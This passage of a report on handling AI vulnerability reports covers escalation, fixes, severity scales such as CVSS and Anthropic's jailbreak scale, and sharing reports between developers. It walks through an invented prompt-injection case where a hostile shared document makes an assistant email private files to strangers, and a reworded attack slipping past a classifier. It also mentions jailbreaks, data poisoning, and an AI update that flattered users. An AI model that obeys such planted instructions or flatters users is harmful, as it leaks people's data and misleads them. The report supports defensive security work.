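The severity rating then sets the deadline for a fix and determines who must be told. FIRST reserves its emergency procedure for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws published without coordination, and "zero days", which usually means flaws with no patch yet. The last category is too broad for an AI company because nearly every new jailbreak would qualify. A narrower trigger could be a universal jailbreak for weapons instructions, or an agent that leaks customers' data.

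For emergencies, FIRST calls for a physical or virtual "situation room" that brings together the response team, developers, lawyers, communications staff and customer support, with one person keeping everyone informed. It also recommends rehearsals so that people know their roles in advance.

At 11:45, the invented company makes the assistant's product manager the owner of the case. At noon, the response and safety teams give it their second-highest rating because strangers could receive private files. That rating requires them to tell the head of security within an hour. The response team lead calls the head of security at 12:20 and adds a lawyer to the case, since the company may have to notify customers if it finds real victims in its logs.

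### Kinds of fix for a model

A conventional vendor may offer a workaround while its engineers write a patch. An AI company has more options, and several of them don't change the model. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions refined instructions, retraining, safety classifiers and safeguards in the product as ways to act on findings from testing and monitoring. The speeds below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

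| Fix | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Hours to days | Blocks some harmless requests and adds a delay |
| Changed system prompt | Minutes to hours | May change answers to unrelated requests |
| Fewer tool permissions | Hours to days | Users lose a function or must approve more steps |
| Retraining | Weeks or longer | May cause needless refusals or bring back old flaws |
| Withdrawal of a feature, or return to an older model | Minutes to hours | Every user loses the feature or newer model |

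**New classifier.** A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The safety team can usually add one without changing the main model, but on a large service even a low error rate blocks many harmless requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would block 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would be attacks, and there would be too many for staff to check by hand. The product team should agree to the error rate before the classifier goes live.

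**Changed system prompt.** The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a product gives its model. A product team can edit it quickly and undo the edit just as fast. An edit gives weak protection against prompt injection, because the model receives the company's instructions and the attacker's text together and may follow either. It is most useful as a stopgap for a few days.

**Restricting tool permissions** is often the most dependable response to prompt injection because it works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, an assistant that cannot email strangers cannot leak files to them by email. The company could instead make users approve each email, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. The product manager should be able to restrict a tool for a few days without approval, but a permanent restriction needs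 approval from whoever promised the function to customers.

**Retraining.** Model trainers can add examples of the attack to the training data so that the model learns to ignore or refuse it. Retraining may protect against more variants than a filter does, but it can also change other behavior unintentionally. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A retrained model therefore needs the same tests and approval as a new release, even if the trainers meant to fix only one flaw.

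Switching off a feature or going back to an older model stops the attack fastest, but it affects every user, and the older model may have flaws that the newer one fixed. An executive should make this decision, and one with that authority should be on duty at all times. Neither step works for models whose weights people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall those copies, though it can publish a safer version.

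If the permanent fix will miss its deadline, someone has to accept the risk openly. FIRST recommends naming in advance who may do so, such as the chief information security officer, and recording the decision in the company's risk register. Otherwise an engineer can in effect accept the risk for the whole company by leaving a ticket open.

At 13:30 on Monday, the invented company's product manager makes the assistant ask for approval before it emails anyone outside the customer's organization. The manager can impose this alone for 72 hours. By 18:00, staff have searched the logs and found no sign of earlier attacks. A new classifier is ready on Wednesday afternoon. In tests it wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 ordinary documents, so the product manager has it warn users instead of blocking the documents. Making the approval step permanent would remove a function the company had advertised, so the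 head of product decides, and approves it the same day, before the 72 hours run out. The trainers add the attack to the examples for their next training run, which is in six weeks.

### Retest and reply

FIRST recommends that quality testers approve a fix before release and that the reporter test it too, if possible. Testers should check every affected version of the product. For an AI fix, they should also run ordinary tasks to check whether the fix broke anything.

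A few failed attacks don't prove that a fix works. If an attack still works with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that still works 20% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and the company would wrongly conclude that the fix had worked. Testers need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of catching an attack that still works 1% of the time. They also need to vary the wording, because repeating the original attack doesn't test whether a slightly different one would succeed.

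The reply should tell the reporter what the company found and what it changed. If the company rejects the report, the reply should state how many times staff tried the attack, on which version, and how to challenge the decision. Even an organization with good access, such as FAR.AI, can struggle to get a firm answer. Developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to make changes, and do not guarantee that they will act.

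In the invented case, testers try the attack 300 times on Thursday, using the original text and variants of it. No file leaves the test account. The researcher then finds a rewording that gets past the classifier, but the assistant still stops to ask for approval. Her result shows that the approval step protects users when the classifier misses an attack. The safety team updates the classifier, and the company sends her its final answer the next Tuesday, eight days after her report.

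### The record and the fear of liability

FIRST wants a tracking system in which everyone on a case can see its history. This history also supplies the figures FIRST recommends collecting, including time to triage and the share of fixes delivered on time. After a serious case, the staff involved hold a postmortem to discuss what went well and what to change.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might avoid keeping such a record because, if someone later misuses the model, victims who sue could use it to show that the company knew of the danger. They quote a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." A company might therefore prefer to leave a report unanswered. As evidence that liability worries AI companies, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability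 for mass harm. OpenAI later retreated from that position.

The incentive is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Support for a liability limit does not show that any company ignored a report for legal reasons, since an overworked or badly organized team could also fail to respond. Silence is also a poor defense, because the reporter's email and the company's automated reply would show that the company was warned, and it would have no proof that it acted. Lawyers can reasonably advise staff to record facts and leave out speculation about blame, but they should not be able to stop the response team from opening a case.

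Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Many vulnerability reports never become serious incidents, so this requirement covers only some of a company's vulnerability records.

The invented company keeps its case open for seven weeks, until the retrained model passes the same tests. At the postmortem, staff ask why nobody had tested the assistant with hostile documents before release, and add the researcher's attack to the tests for future versions.

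### Reports from staff

Employees find vulnerabilities too. When these affect users, FIRST advises companies to score and report them as they would an outsider's findings. An engineer who finds a prompt injection should be able to open a case with the response team without first persuading a manager. Some employees will still need another route, for example if a manager wants to delay a launch-blocking report until after the launch.

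California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting the most serious risks. A developer is in this group if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. As of late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions.

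The channel is mainly for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The invented email flaw would not qualify, but a universal jailbreak for biological weapons might if the company knew of it and did nothing.

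The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and share summaries with its officers and directors every quarter. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must give staff written notice of their rights each year. The monthly updates require a two-way messaging system that hides the employee's name, which an ordinary anonymous form cannot provide. The quarterly summaries reach people above the manager who may have blocked the report.

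The Institute for Law & AI identifies several gaps in the act. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to attack models before release. The definition of a "covered" employee is also unclear, and could include anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. Finally, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must have "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but weakly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act. A company can close these gaps itself by opening the channel to everyone who works on its models and protecting every report made in good faith.

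### What companies publish about their escalation paths

AI companies describe their escalation processes in voluntary reports to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The reports follow from the Hiroshima AI Process, a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In an early review of 19 of them, the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* found that most organizations were building AI risk into their management systems, generally with incident response protocols and in some cases with board oversight. This finding doesn't show how quickly the protocols work. Brookings adds that the format makes the reports hard to compare.

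Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains almost nothing about escalation. Anthropic answers the question of how it addresses vulnerabilities and incidents, and whether it documents the steps it takes, by referring readers to a section of its website. That section, reproduced in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, lists places to send a report, including private bounties and an email address for safety issues and jailbreaks. The Hiroshima report itself does not state who handles a submission next, how fast, or who can withdraw a model. According to OpenAI's 2025 report, staff document test results, model developers, product teams and risk reviewers examine them, and the company sets priorities by impact, feasibility and its risk thresholds. Both companies submitted new reports in the round that the OECD published in October 2026.

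OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a fuller account. The company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan covers problems that come to light through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event counts as an incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams then investigate the problem's cause and extent, contain it and work on a longer-term solution. They may also review the incident afterward. These steps follow nearly the same order as ISO/IEC 30111. But the section on incidents gives no severity levels or deadlines for internal steps, so an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had followed its plan in a particular case.

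The Future of Life Institute asked companies about emergency response for its 2025 safety index. OpenAI said it has escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, and that it can quickly restore an earlier model worldwide or restrict what a model can do. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was more specific. It reported a written plan with an emergency threshold, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It said it could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year and had held at least one live drill. The institute's comparison lists no similar account from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

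These are the companies' own descriptions, and the best evidence in them is OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, because the public could see it happen. A drill shows that a company can act once somebody has decided to, but not that a stranger's report would reach the person who decides, which is where the xAI report seems to have failed. Companies could give better evidence by publishing figures that FIRST already tells response teams to collect, such as how often the first reply goes out on time and how long triage takes.

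## Rating how serious a report is

A severity rating scores how much harm a vulnerability could do. It sets the deadline for a fix and determines who must be told. If the company pays for reports, the rating usually also determines how much the reporter earns. In its classification for online services, Microsoft commits to always putting "important" and "critical" flaws first.

A serious flaw that is rated too low waits in the queue behind trivial ones. If reports are routinely rated too high, the executive on duty gets so many calls at night that the top rating no longer shows which reports are urgent. Reviewers therefore need a scale that gives the same rating when two people apply it to the same report. Software companies have had such a scale for about two decades, but it covers only some AI vulnerabilities.

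### CVSS and where it fits

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a reviewer's answers to set questions into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, owns it. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* divides the questions into three groups. The Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. The Temporal group covers qualities that change over time, such as whether attack code is circulating, and the Environmental group covers one user's circumstances. Most published scores are Base scores.

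In version 3.1, the Base score for a flaw whose damage stays within the vulnerable component is the sum of two numbers, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low loss and 0.56 for high loss. The other four values reflect how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to act.

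This scoring method works well for the leaking email assistant from the invented case. An attacker can reach the assistant over the internet (0.85), with a simple attack (0.77) and no prior access (0.85), but the victim has to open the shared document (0.62). The leak causes a high loss of confidentiality. These values give an impact of 3.60 and an exploitability of 2.84, for a score of 6.5, or "medium". If the assistant read shared documents without being asked, the 0.62 would rise to 0.85 and the score to 7.5, or "high".

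CVSS fits less well when an attack works only some of the time. It has two settings for complexity, one for attacks that an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly and one for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control. The email attack worked in 31 of 50 attempts, so a reviewer could defend either setting. Choosing the second lowers the score from 6.5 to 5.3.

CVSS can't rate how serious a jailbreak is. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, nobody's data leaks, no records change and the service stays up. The impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability (*C*, *I* and *A*) are all 0, so CVSS sets the whole score to 0. A reviewer could count the altered answer as a low loss of integrity and arrive at 5.3, but a jailbreak that produced a rude joke would also get 5.3. Version 4.0, the latest, replaces the formula with a lookup table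 and still gives 0 to a flaw that harms no computer system. In *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, Intigriti, a company that hosts bounty programs, similarly considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but not for AI safety ones.

Security teams also criticize CVSS for a reason unrelated to AI. A Base score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a practitioner's newsletter article from the summer of 2026, cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A US government directive, CISA's BOD 26-04, replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision framework called SSVC, which considers factors such as active exploitation. AI companies that host their own models are better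 placed to check for exploitation than most software vendors, because they can search their logs for an attack, while a vendor usually can't see what happens on its customers' machines.

### Microsoft's classification for AI systems

Microsoft published a severity classification for AI in August 2023, with the announcement *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. It uses the same four ratings that Microsoft gives vulnerabilities in its other products: critical, important, moderate and low. For ordinary software, "moderate" means that something such as a login requirement greatly limits the impact, according to Tripwire's *Understanding Microsoft's CVSS v3.1 Ratings and Severity Scores*. For AI, Microsoft sorts vulnerabilities into three categories and rates each one by its consequences. The table gives the ratings as of November 2024.

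| Category | Vulnerability | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation: changing a model's answer to one request | Prompt injection, or a subtly altered input, that takes another user's data or acts on that user's behalf | Critical if the victim does nothing; important if the victim must click |
| | The same attacks, if they only change the output | No rating; "content-related issue" |
| Model manipulation: interfering with training | Poisoned training data, code or settings | Critical if the model's output affects other users; low if only the attacker |
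| Inferential information disclosure: working out secrets from a model's answers | Copying the model itself | Critical, important or low, depending on how secret the model is |
| | Reconstructing training records, or inferring sensitive facts in them | Important, moderate or low, depending on the data |
| | Learning whether a record was in the training data, or what share of records is of a sensitive type | Moderate or low, depending on the data |
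| | Extracting another user's input | Important or low, depending on the data |
| | Extracting the system prompt | Not in scope |

Reviewers also consider how easy the attack is, and Microsoft reserves the right to rate anything the list leaves out at its own discretion.

The classification is easier to apply than CVSS because it describes outcomes that a reviewer can recognize. The email flaw would be "important" if the victim has to open the document and "critical" if not. The same distinction moved the CVSS score from 6.5 to 7.5, although Microsoft's words sound more urgent. The third category also covers attacks that CVSS handles poorly. For example, someone who works out from a model's answers that a particular patient's record was in its training data has learned something private without opening any file. Microsoft counts such an attack only if the attacker can be reasonably confident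 of the answer.

The rule for poisoning is cruder. Microsoft rates a poisoned model "critical" whenever other users see its output, so a hidden trigger that inserts a silly slogan gets the same rating as one that inserts insecure code. A prompt injection that inserts the same slogan gets no rating. Microsoft may have reasoned that poisoning affects everyone who uses the model and is harder to undo, but the harm also depends on what the model outputs.

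Like CVSS, Microsoft's classification doesn't rate the severity of jailbreaks. Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI. Such principles can help a reviewer decide that an answer is unacceptable, but they don't rank unacceptable answers by urgency. Jailbreak researchers have had a similar problem. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that most evaluation methods return only a yes or a no, without measuring how severe the harm is. Methods with more dimensions tend to apply the same ones to every case, even when they make no sense. For example, some judge hate speech by its truthfulness.

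### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, as it restored access to Claude Fable 5 after a suspension prompted by the US government. It outlined the idea on June 30 and published a fuller draft in early July, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic says the scale is meant to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak's risk in the same terms.

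The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but doesn't specify the multiple. If it were five, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low ones.

A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

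| Axis | What the reviewer asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
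| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to reproduce and still give a professional hacker a new capability. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one working answer out of twenty still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

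The reviewer then adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples at the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless database-attack exercise like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Two rules modify the total. The first is that a jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated informational, whatever its other scores. Each step on the scale multiplies the danger, so adding scores amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, and multiplying by zero gain should give zero. The scale needs a separate rule for this because zero plus three high scores is still a high total.

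Under the second rule, reviewers may raise the final level above the calculated one but may never lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to protect. Or it may combine with other unfixed findings into something worse. The first reason corrects a weakness of adding scores, which would give a narrow, unreliable and secret jailbreak a low total even if its one success were a disaster.

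Because of the discoverability axis, a jailbreak posted online scores higher than an equally powerful one reported privately. That is right if the score sets how fast the company must respond. But if the same score set a reward, the company would pay more to a researcher who carelessly posted a jailbreak than to one who reported it privately. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks doesn't pay, so the problem hasn't come up there, but a company that used the scale for a bounty should leave discoverability out when setting payments.

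The next table applies all three systems to the same reports. The CVSS and Microsoft ratings follow from their published rules, and Anthropic assigned the CJS levels for the two cyber jailbreaks.

| Report | CVSS 3.1 | Microsoft | CJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaks a file when the victim opens a document | 6.5, medium | Important | Not covered |
| Same leak with no action by the victim | 7.5, high | Critical | Not covered |
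| Public jailbreak for many cyberattack tasks | 0 | Content-related issue | CJS-4 |
| Jailbreak that yields tutorial material on database attacks | 0 | Content-related issue | CJS-0 |
| Universal jailbreak for biological weapons | 0 | Content-related issue | Not covered |

A company that handles all five kinds of report therefore needs at least two scales, plus a third for the last row. When an attack falls under two scales, such as a hijacked agent that also writes attack code, it is safest to rate it on both and act on the higher rating.

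Resilient Cyber has a different criticism, that CJS ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak can do a business far more harm if it works on an agent that controls live systems than if it works on a customer service chatbot. This difference matters less for the question Anthropic is asking, because a criminal who wants help writing malware gains about the same from either model. The business can rate its own risk separately, based on what the agent can reach, which is what the Environmental group in CVSS is for. Resilient Cyber expects most businesses won't do this, since few did it for CVSS.

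In late November 2026, Anthropic was still calling its text an early draft and had no revised version in place. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a second, CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to the first three CJS axes. The Forum probably built on Anthropic's draft, though this resemblance is the only evidence for that.

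OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing a broader system called AIVSS, which was at version 0.8 according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. It covers poisoned data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks, and its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies. Resilient Cyber recommends developing a common standard through AIVSS, but the newsletter's author is one of the project's founders.

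### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers take over servers and became public in December 2021. In the hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have done so in December 2021. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a large part of the internet, so Anthropic rates it as severe.

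The example then moves to the present. The model responds to the same jailbreak in the same way, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. CJS measures how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, so the capability gain is now zero, the scoring ends, and the jailbreak is rated informational. By contrast, Log4Shell's CVSS Base score has stayed at 10 since 2021 because it describes the software flaw, which is as bad as ever on a server that nobody has updated.

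A good argument for measuring it this way is that Anthropic wants defenders to be able to use its models to find and repair flaws, and if many other models can find the same flaw, refusing to help mostly hurts defenders. The Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that a cyber capability considered advanced today may become common defensive practice. A fixed list of forbidden capabilities would therefore soon be full of ones that everyone uses.

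A vulnerability's rating can fall without anyone fixing it. The rule against lowering a level protects the result of one assessment, but a later assessment uses a new baseline. A developer could leave a severe jailbreak open for a year, wait for competitors to catch up and then reclassify it as informational. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". It also notes that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carried on, and it leaves open whether the baseline should be fixed or updated.

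Risk creep is worst when developers can count each other's failures as existing tools. If jailbroken models from two companies can both write the same dangerous attack code, each company can point to the other's model and conclude that its own adds no capability. Neither then has a reason to act, although attackers would lose the capability if both companies fixed their models. Anthropic's first outline included other, weaker AI models among the existing tools. A sensible limit would be to count another hosted model only if it gives the same help without a jailbreak. Models that people can download are different, because fixing other models won't take the ability away from someone who has a copy.

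The choice of baseline also affects the rating more than any other judgment. For a jailbreak that is public, broad and easy to use, changing the capability gain from zero to one could move the rating from the bottom of the scale to near the top. Anthropic had a stake in this choice. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's own tests had shown that several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the behavior that led to Fable 5's suspension. That jailbreak would rate at or near zero on a scale based on capability gain. Anthropic may well have been right about the case, and the criterion is reasonable either way, but the example shows why a developer shouldn't be the only one to choose the baseline.

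Copying the CJS rubric for biological or chemical weapons and changing only the examples would be a mistake. A moving baseline suits cyberattacks better, because once scanners can detect a software flaw, defenders can find and patch it, whereas nobody is safer when a second model can explain how to make a pathogen. CJS also gives its highest scores to jailbreaks that help skilled hackers, but in biology the larger danger could be help that enables a novice to make a weapon.

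### Who does the grading

Developers rate the jailbreaks in their own models, often by rules that outsiders can't read. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this leads to inconsistent and lenient ratings. A jailbreak that gets the top rating from one developer "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so confirming a universal jailbreak does some damage to their reputation. In their bounty programs covering biological and similar weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic grade submissions against rubrics that participants never see. After OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no way to appeal if their submissions failed.

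Developers have an incentive to underrate the severity of reports, but the evidence that they act on it comes mostly from the two authors' dealings with them. Developers dispute the severity of what Gleave's organization finds, and they may sometimes be right. A fair test would be to have the developer and independent experts rate the same set of jailbreaks, without either seeing the other's ratings, and compare the results.

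Developers have some arguments for rating their own flaws. Vendors of ordinary software do it too, and Microsoft uses a classification it wrote itself. A developer also knows things that an outside grader doesn't, such as whether a second safeguard would have caught the attack or whether the logs show anyone using it. Anthropic says it consulted partners and the government on the CJS draft and wants criticism from everyone else. Google has argued that the impact of a jailbreak in a user's own session is hard to judge, which is one of its reasons for having no jailbreak program. If that's true, it is also a reason for developers to agree on a method for judging it.

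The comparison with software supports the critics. A software vendor may choose the values that go into a CVSS score, but FIRST owns the scoring system, and vendors normally publish those values with the score. Anyone who thinks an attack was easier than the vendor claimed can change one value and recalculate, which isn't possible with an unpublished rubric. Resilient Cyber expects a scale owned by the companies it rates to have a credibility problem, and would give it to an industry-wide body such as OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI.

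Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a submission counts as high severity. The rubric should draw on existing standards where there are any, and they suggest BioTIER for biology. If the developer does the grading, a reporter who disagrees with the rating should be able to ask an independent expert to apply the same rubric. The developer could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include these cases. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside organization to do the grading, using one rubric for every company.

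If a public rubric for biological weapons precisely listed the most dangerous answers, an attacker could learn from it what to ask for. Developers can avoid this by publishing the criteria, such as how much expertise an answer replaces and how many steps of the process it covers, and showing the specific examples only to vetted experts. Anthropic has already published its cyber draft at about that level of detail.

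Independent checking is also practical, at least for a single important case. After the report that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified the result, according to Resilient Cyber. Government testers can't do that for every submission, but appeals could be limited to reports that the reporter rates in the top two levels and the developer rates lower, which would be a small share of the total.

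A useful record of a rating includes the score on each axis, the date, the tools the reviewer used as the baseline and the name of whoever approved any change. If the level later falls, the record should show whether the company fixed the jailbreak or other tools overtook it. Published statistics should give the number of jailbreaks at each level, because an average would hide the worst cases. For example, nine jailbreaks at CJS-1 and one at CJS-4 average out to 1.3.

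## Telling other developers, coordinators and governments

A company can fix only its own products, so someone has to pass a report on if it describes a weakness that other companies' products share or a danger that a government may need to prepare for. A company can contact another developer directly, use a sharing agreement among members of an industry body, go through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, or notify a government. None of these routes yet works for every kind of AI vulnerability, and the law seldom requires a company to use one before harm occurs.

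### When a report should leave the company

As soon as the response team has reproduced the flaw, it should ask who else has the same flaw, because the team then knows how the attack works. The table gives one workable set of rules.

| What staff find | Whom to tell | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The cause lies in another company's model or code | That company | Its security contact |
| The technique probably works on other developers' models | Those developers | Direct contact, or the Frontier Model Forum for its members |
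| Many products share the flaw and nobody has a list of them | Every affected vendor | CERT/CC |
| Attackers are using the flaw, or someone has suffered serious harm | Regulators and affected customers | The channel the law prescribes |
| The flaw could help someone cause mass casualties | A government body that can test the claim | A named contact, agreed in advance |

The invented company whose assistant leaked files by email would have had reason to warn its competitors, because their assistants also read shared documents and send messages. It could have done so on Monday afternoon, once the approval step protected its own customers, without waiting seven weeks for the retrained model. It should first have asked the researcher, who might have wanted to contact the other companies herself. A useful warning would have included the technique, the success rate (31 of 50 tries), a contact and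 the planned publication date.

Notifying more recipients also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking the report before the fix. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6% with three recipients (1 − 0.98^3) and about 22% with twelve. For a dangerous jailbreak, a company can limit the risk by sending the full method only to developers whose models are vulnerable to it and a short summary to everyone else. Secrecy offers less protection when a hobbyist could rediscover the attack in an afternoon, so in that case the company should warn more people sooner.

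### Sharing between developers

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Developers have an obvious reason not to share, because warning a rival helps the rival and means admitting a failure of their own, while any benefit comes later, if the rival warns them in return.

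In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which its member firms share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use this channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how often members share warnings. The agreement also doesn't help developers outside the Forum.

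Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to share their defenses. A set of examples for training a classifier may help another company more than a description of the attack, because its engineers can start building a filter immediately. They compare this to car companies sharing crash data from self-driving cars.

Developers have a particular duty to pass on what they learn through private bounties. If confidentiality terms prevent the person who found a jailbreak from telling other developers, only the developer that ran the bounty can tell them. Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks leaves researchers free to tell other affected companies.

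An earlier case shows how much work it takes to notify a whole industry. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge found a flaw that made program code look different to a human reviewer than to a computer. It affected most programming languages and many code editors. In 2021 they reported it to 19 companies and organizations. Some wanted web forms, while others wanted encrypted email or submissions through an outside platform. All 19 acknowledged the report, but only nine committed to a patch during the 99-day embargo. Boucher and Anderson also brought in CERT/CC, whose platform let the affected vendors discuss the flaw in one place. Their paper *Talking Trojan* (2022) describes the process and compares it with the response to a similar attack on language-processing systems.

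That flaw had a fairly clear remedy, but each of the 19 recipients still made its own decision. A jailbreak that works on several chatbots has fewer obvious recipients, but they disagree more about whether it is a vulnerability.

### FLARE-AI and its 12-system audit

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one AI flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. To reduce this work, they built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool.

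Before building it, Longpre and colleagues audited 12 reporting systems. Four belonged to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The others belonged to security coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, public databases of AI incidents, and a few other organizations. The researchers compared what people could report to each system, what questions they were asked, and what happened afterward. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. They presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

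They identified five problems and designed a response to each.

| Problem | What the audit found | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find and poorly explained | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels; only 3 of 12 systems allow anonymity | A page that lists 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
| Scopes and categories don't match | Some systems take only vulnerabilities, others only incidents | Accepts any flaw or incident, and sorts it with short questions |
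| Forms ask for different things | Between 7 and 53 fields | 6 required fields, and up to 30 in all |
| Reports stay where they arrive | 8 of 12 systems coordinate with other organizations | One report that can go to many recipients |
| Little guidance on illegal material | Most systems give none | Sends the person to the proper authorities |

The experts disagreed most about how many fields the form should have. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which later questions appear, so someone reporting a harmless malfunction doesn't have to describe an attacker.

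Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a reporter has already published a flaw or is about to, but the audit also found that only CERT/CC and Google asked about this in their forms. Any company could add the question to its own form.

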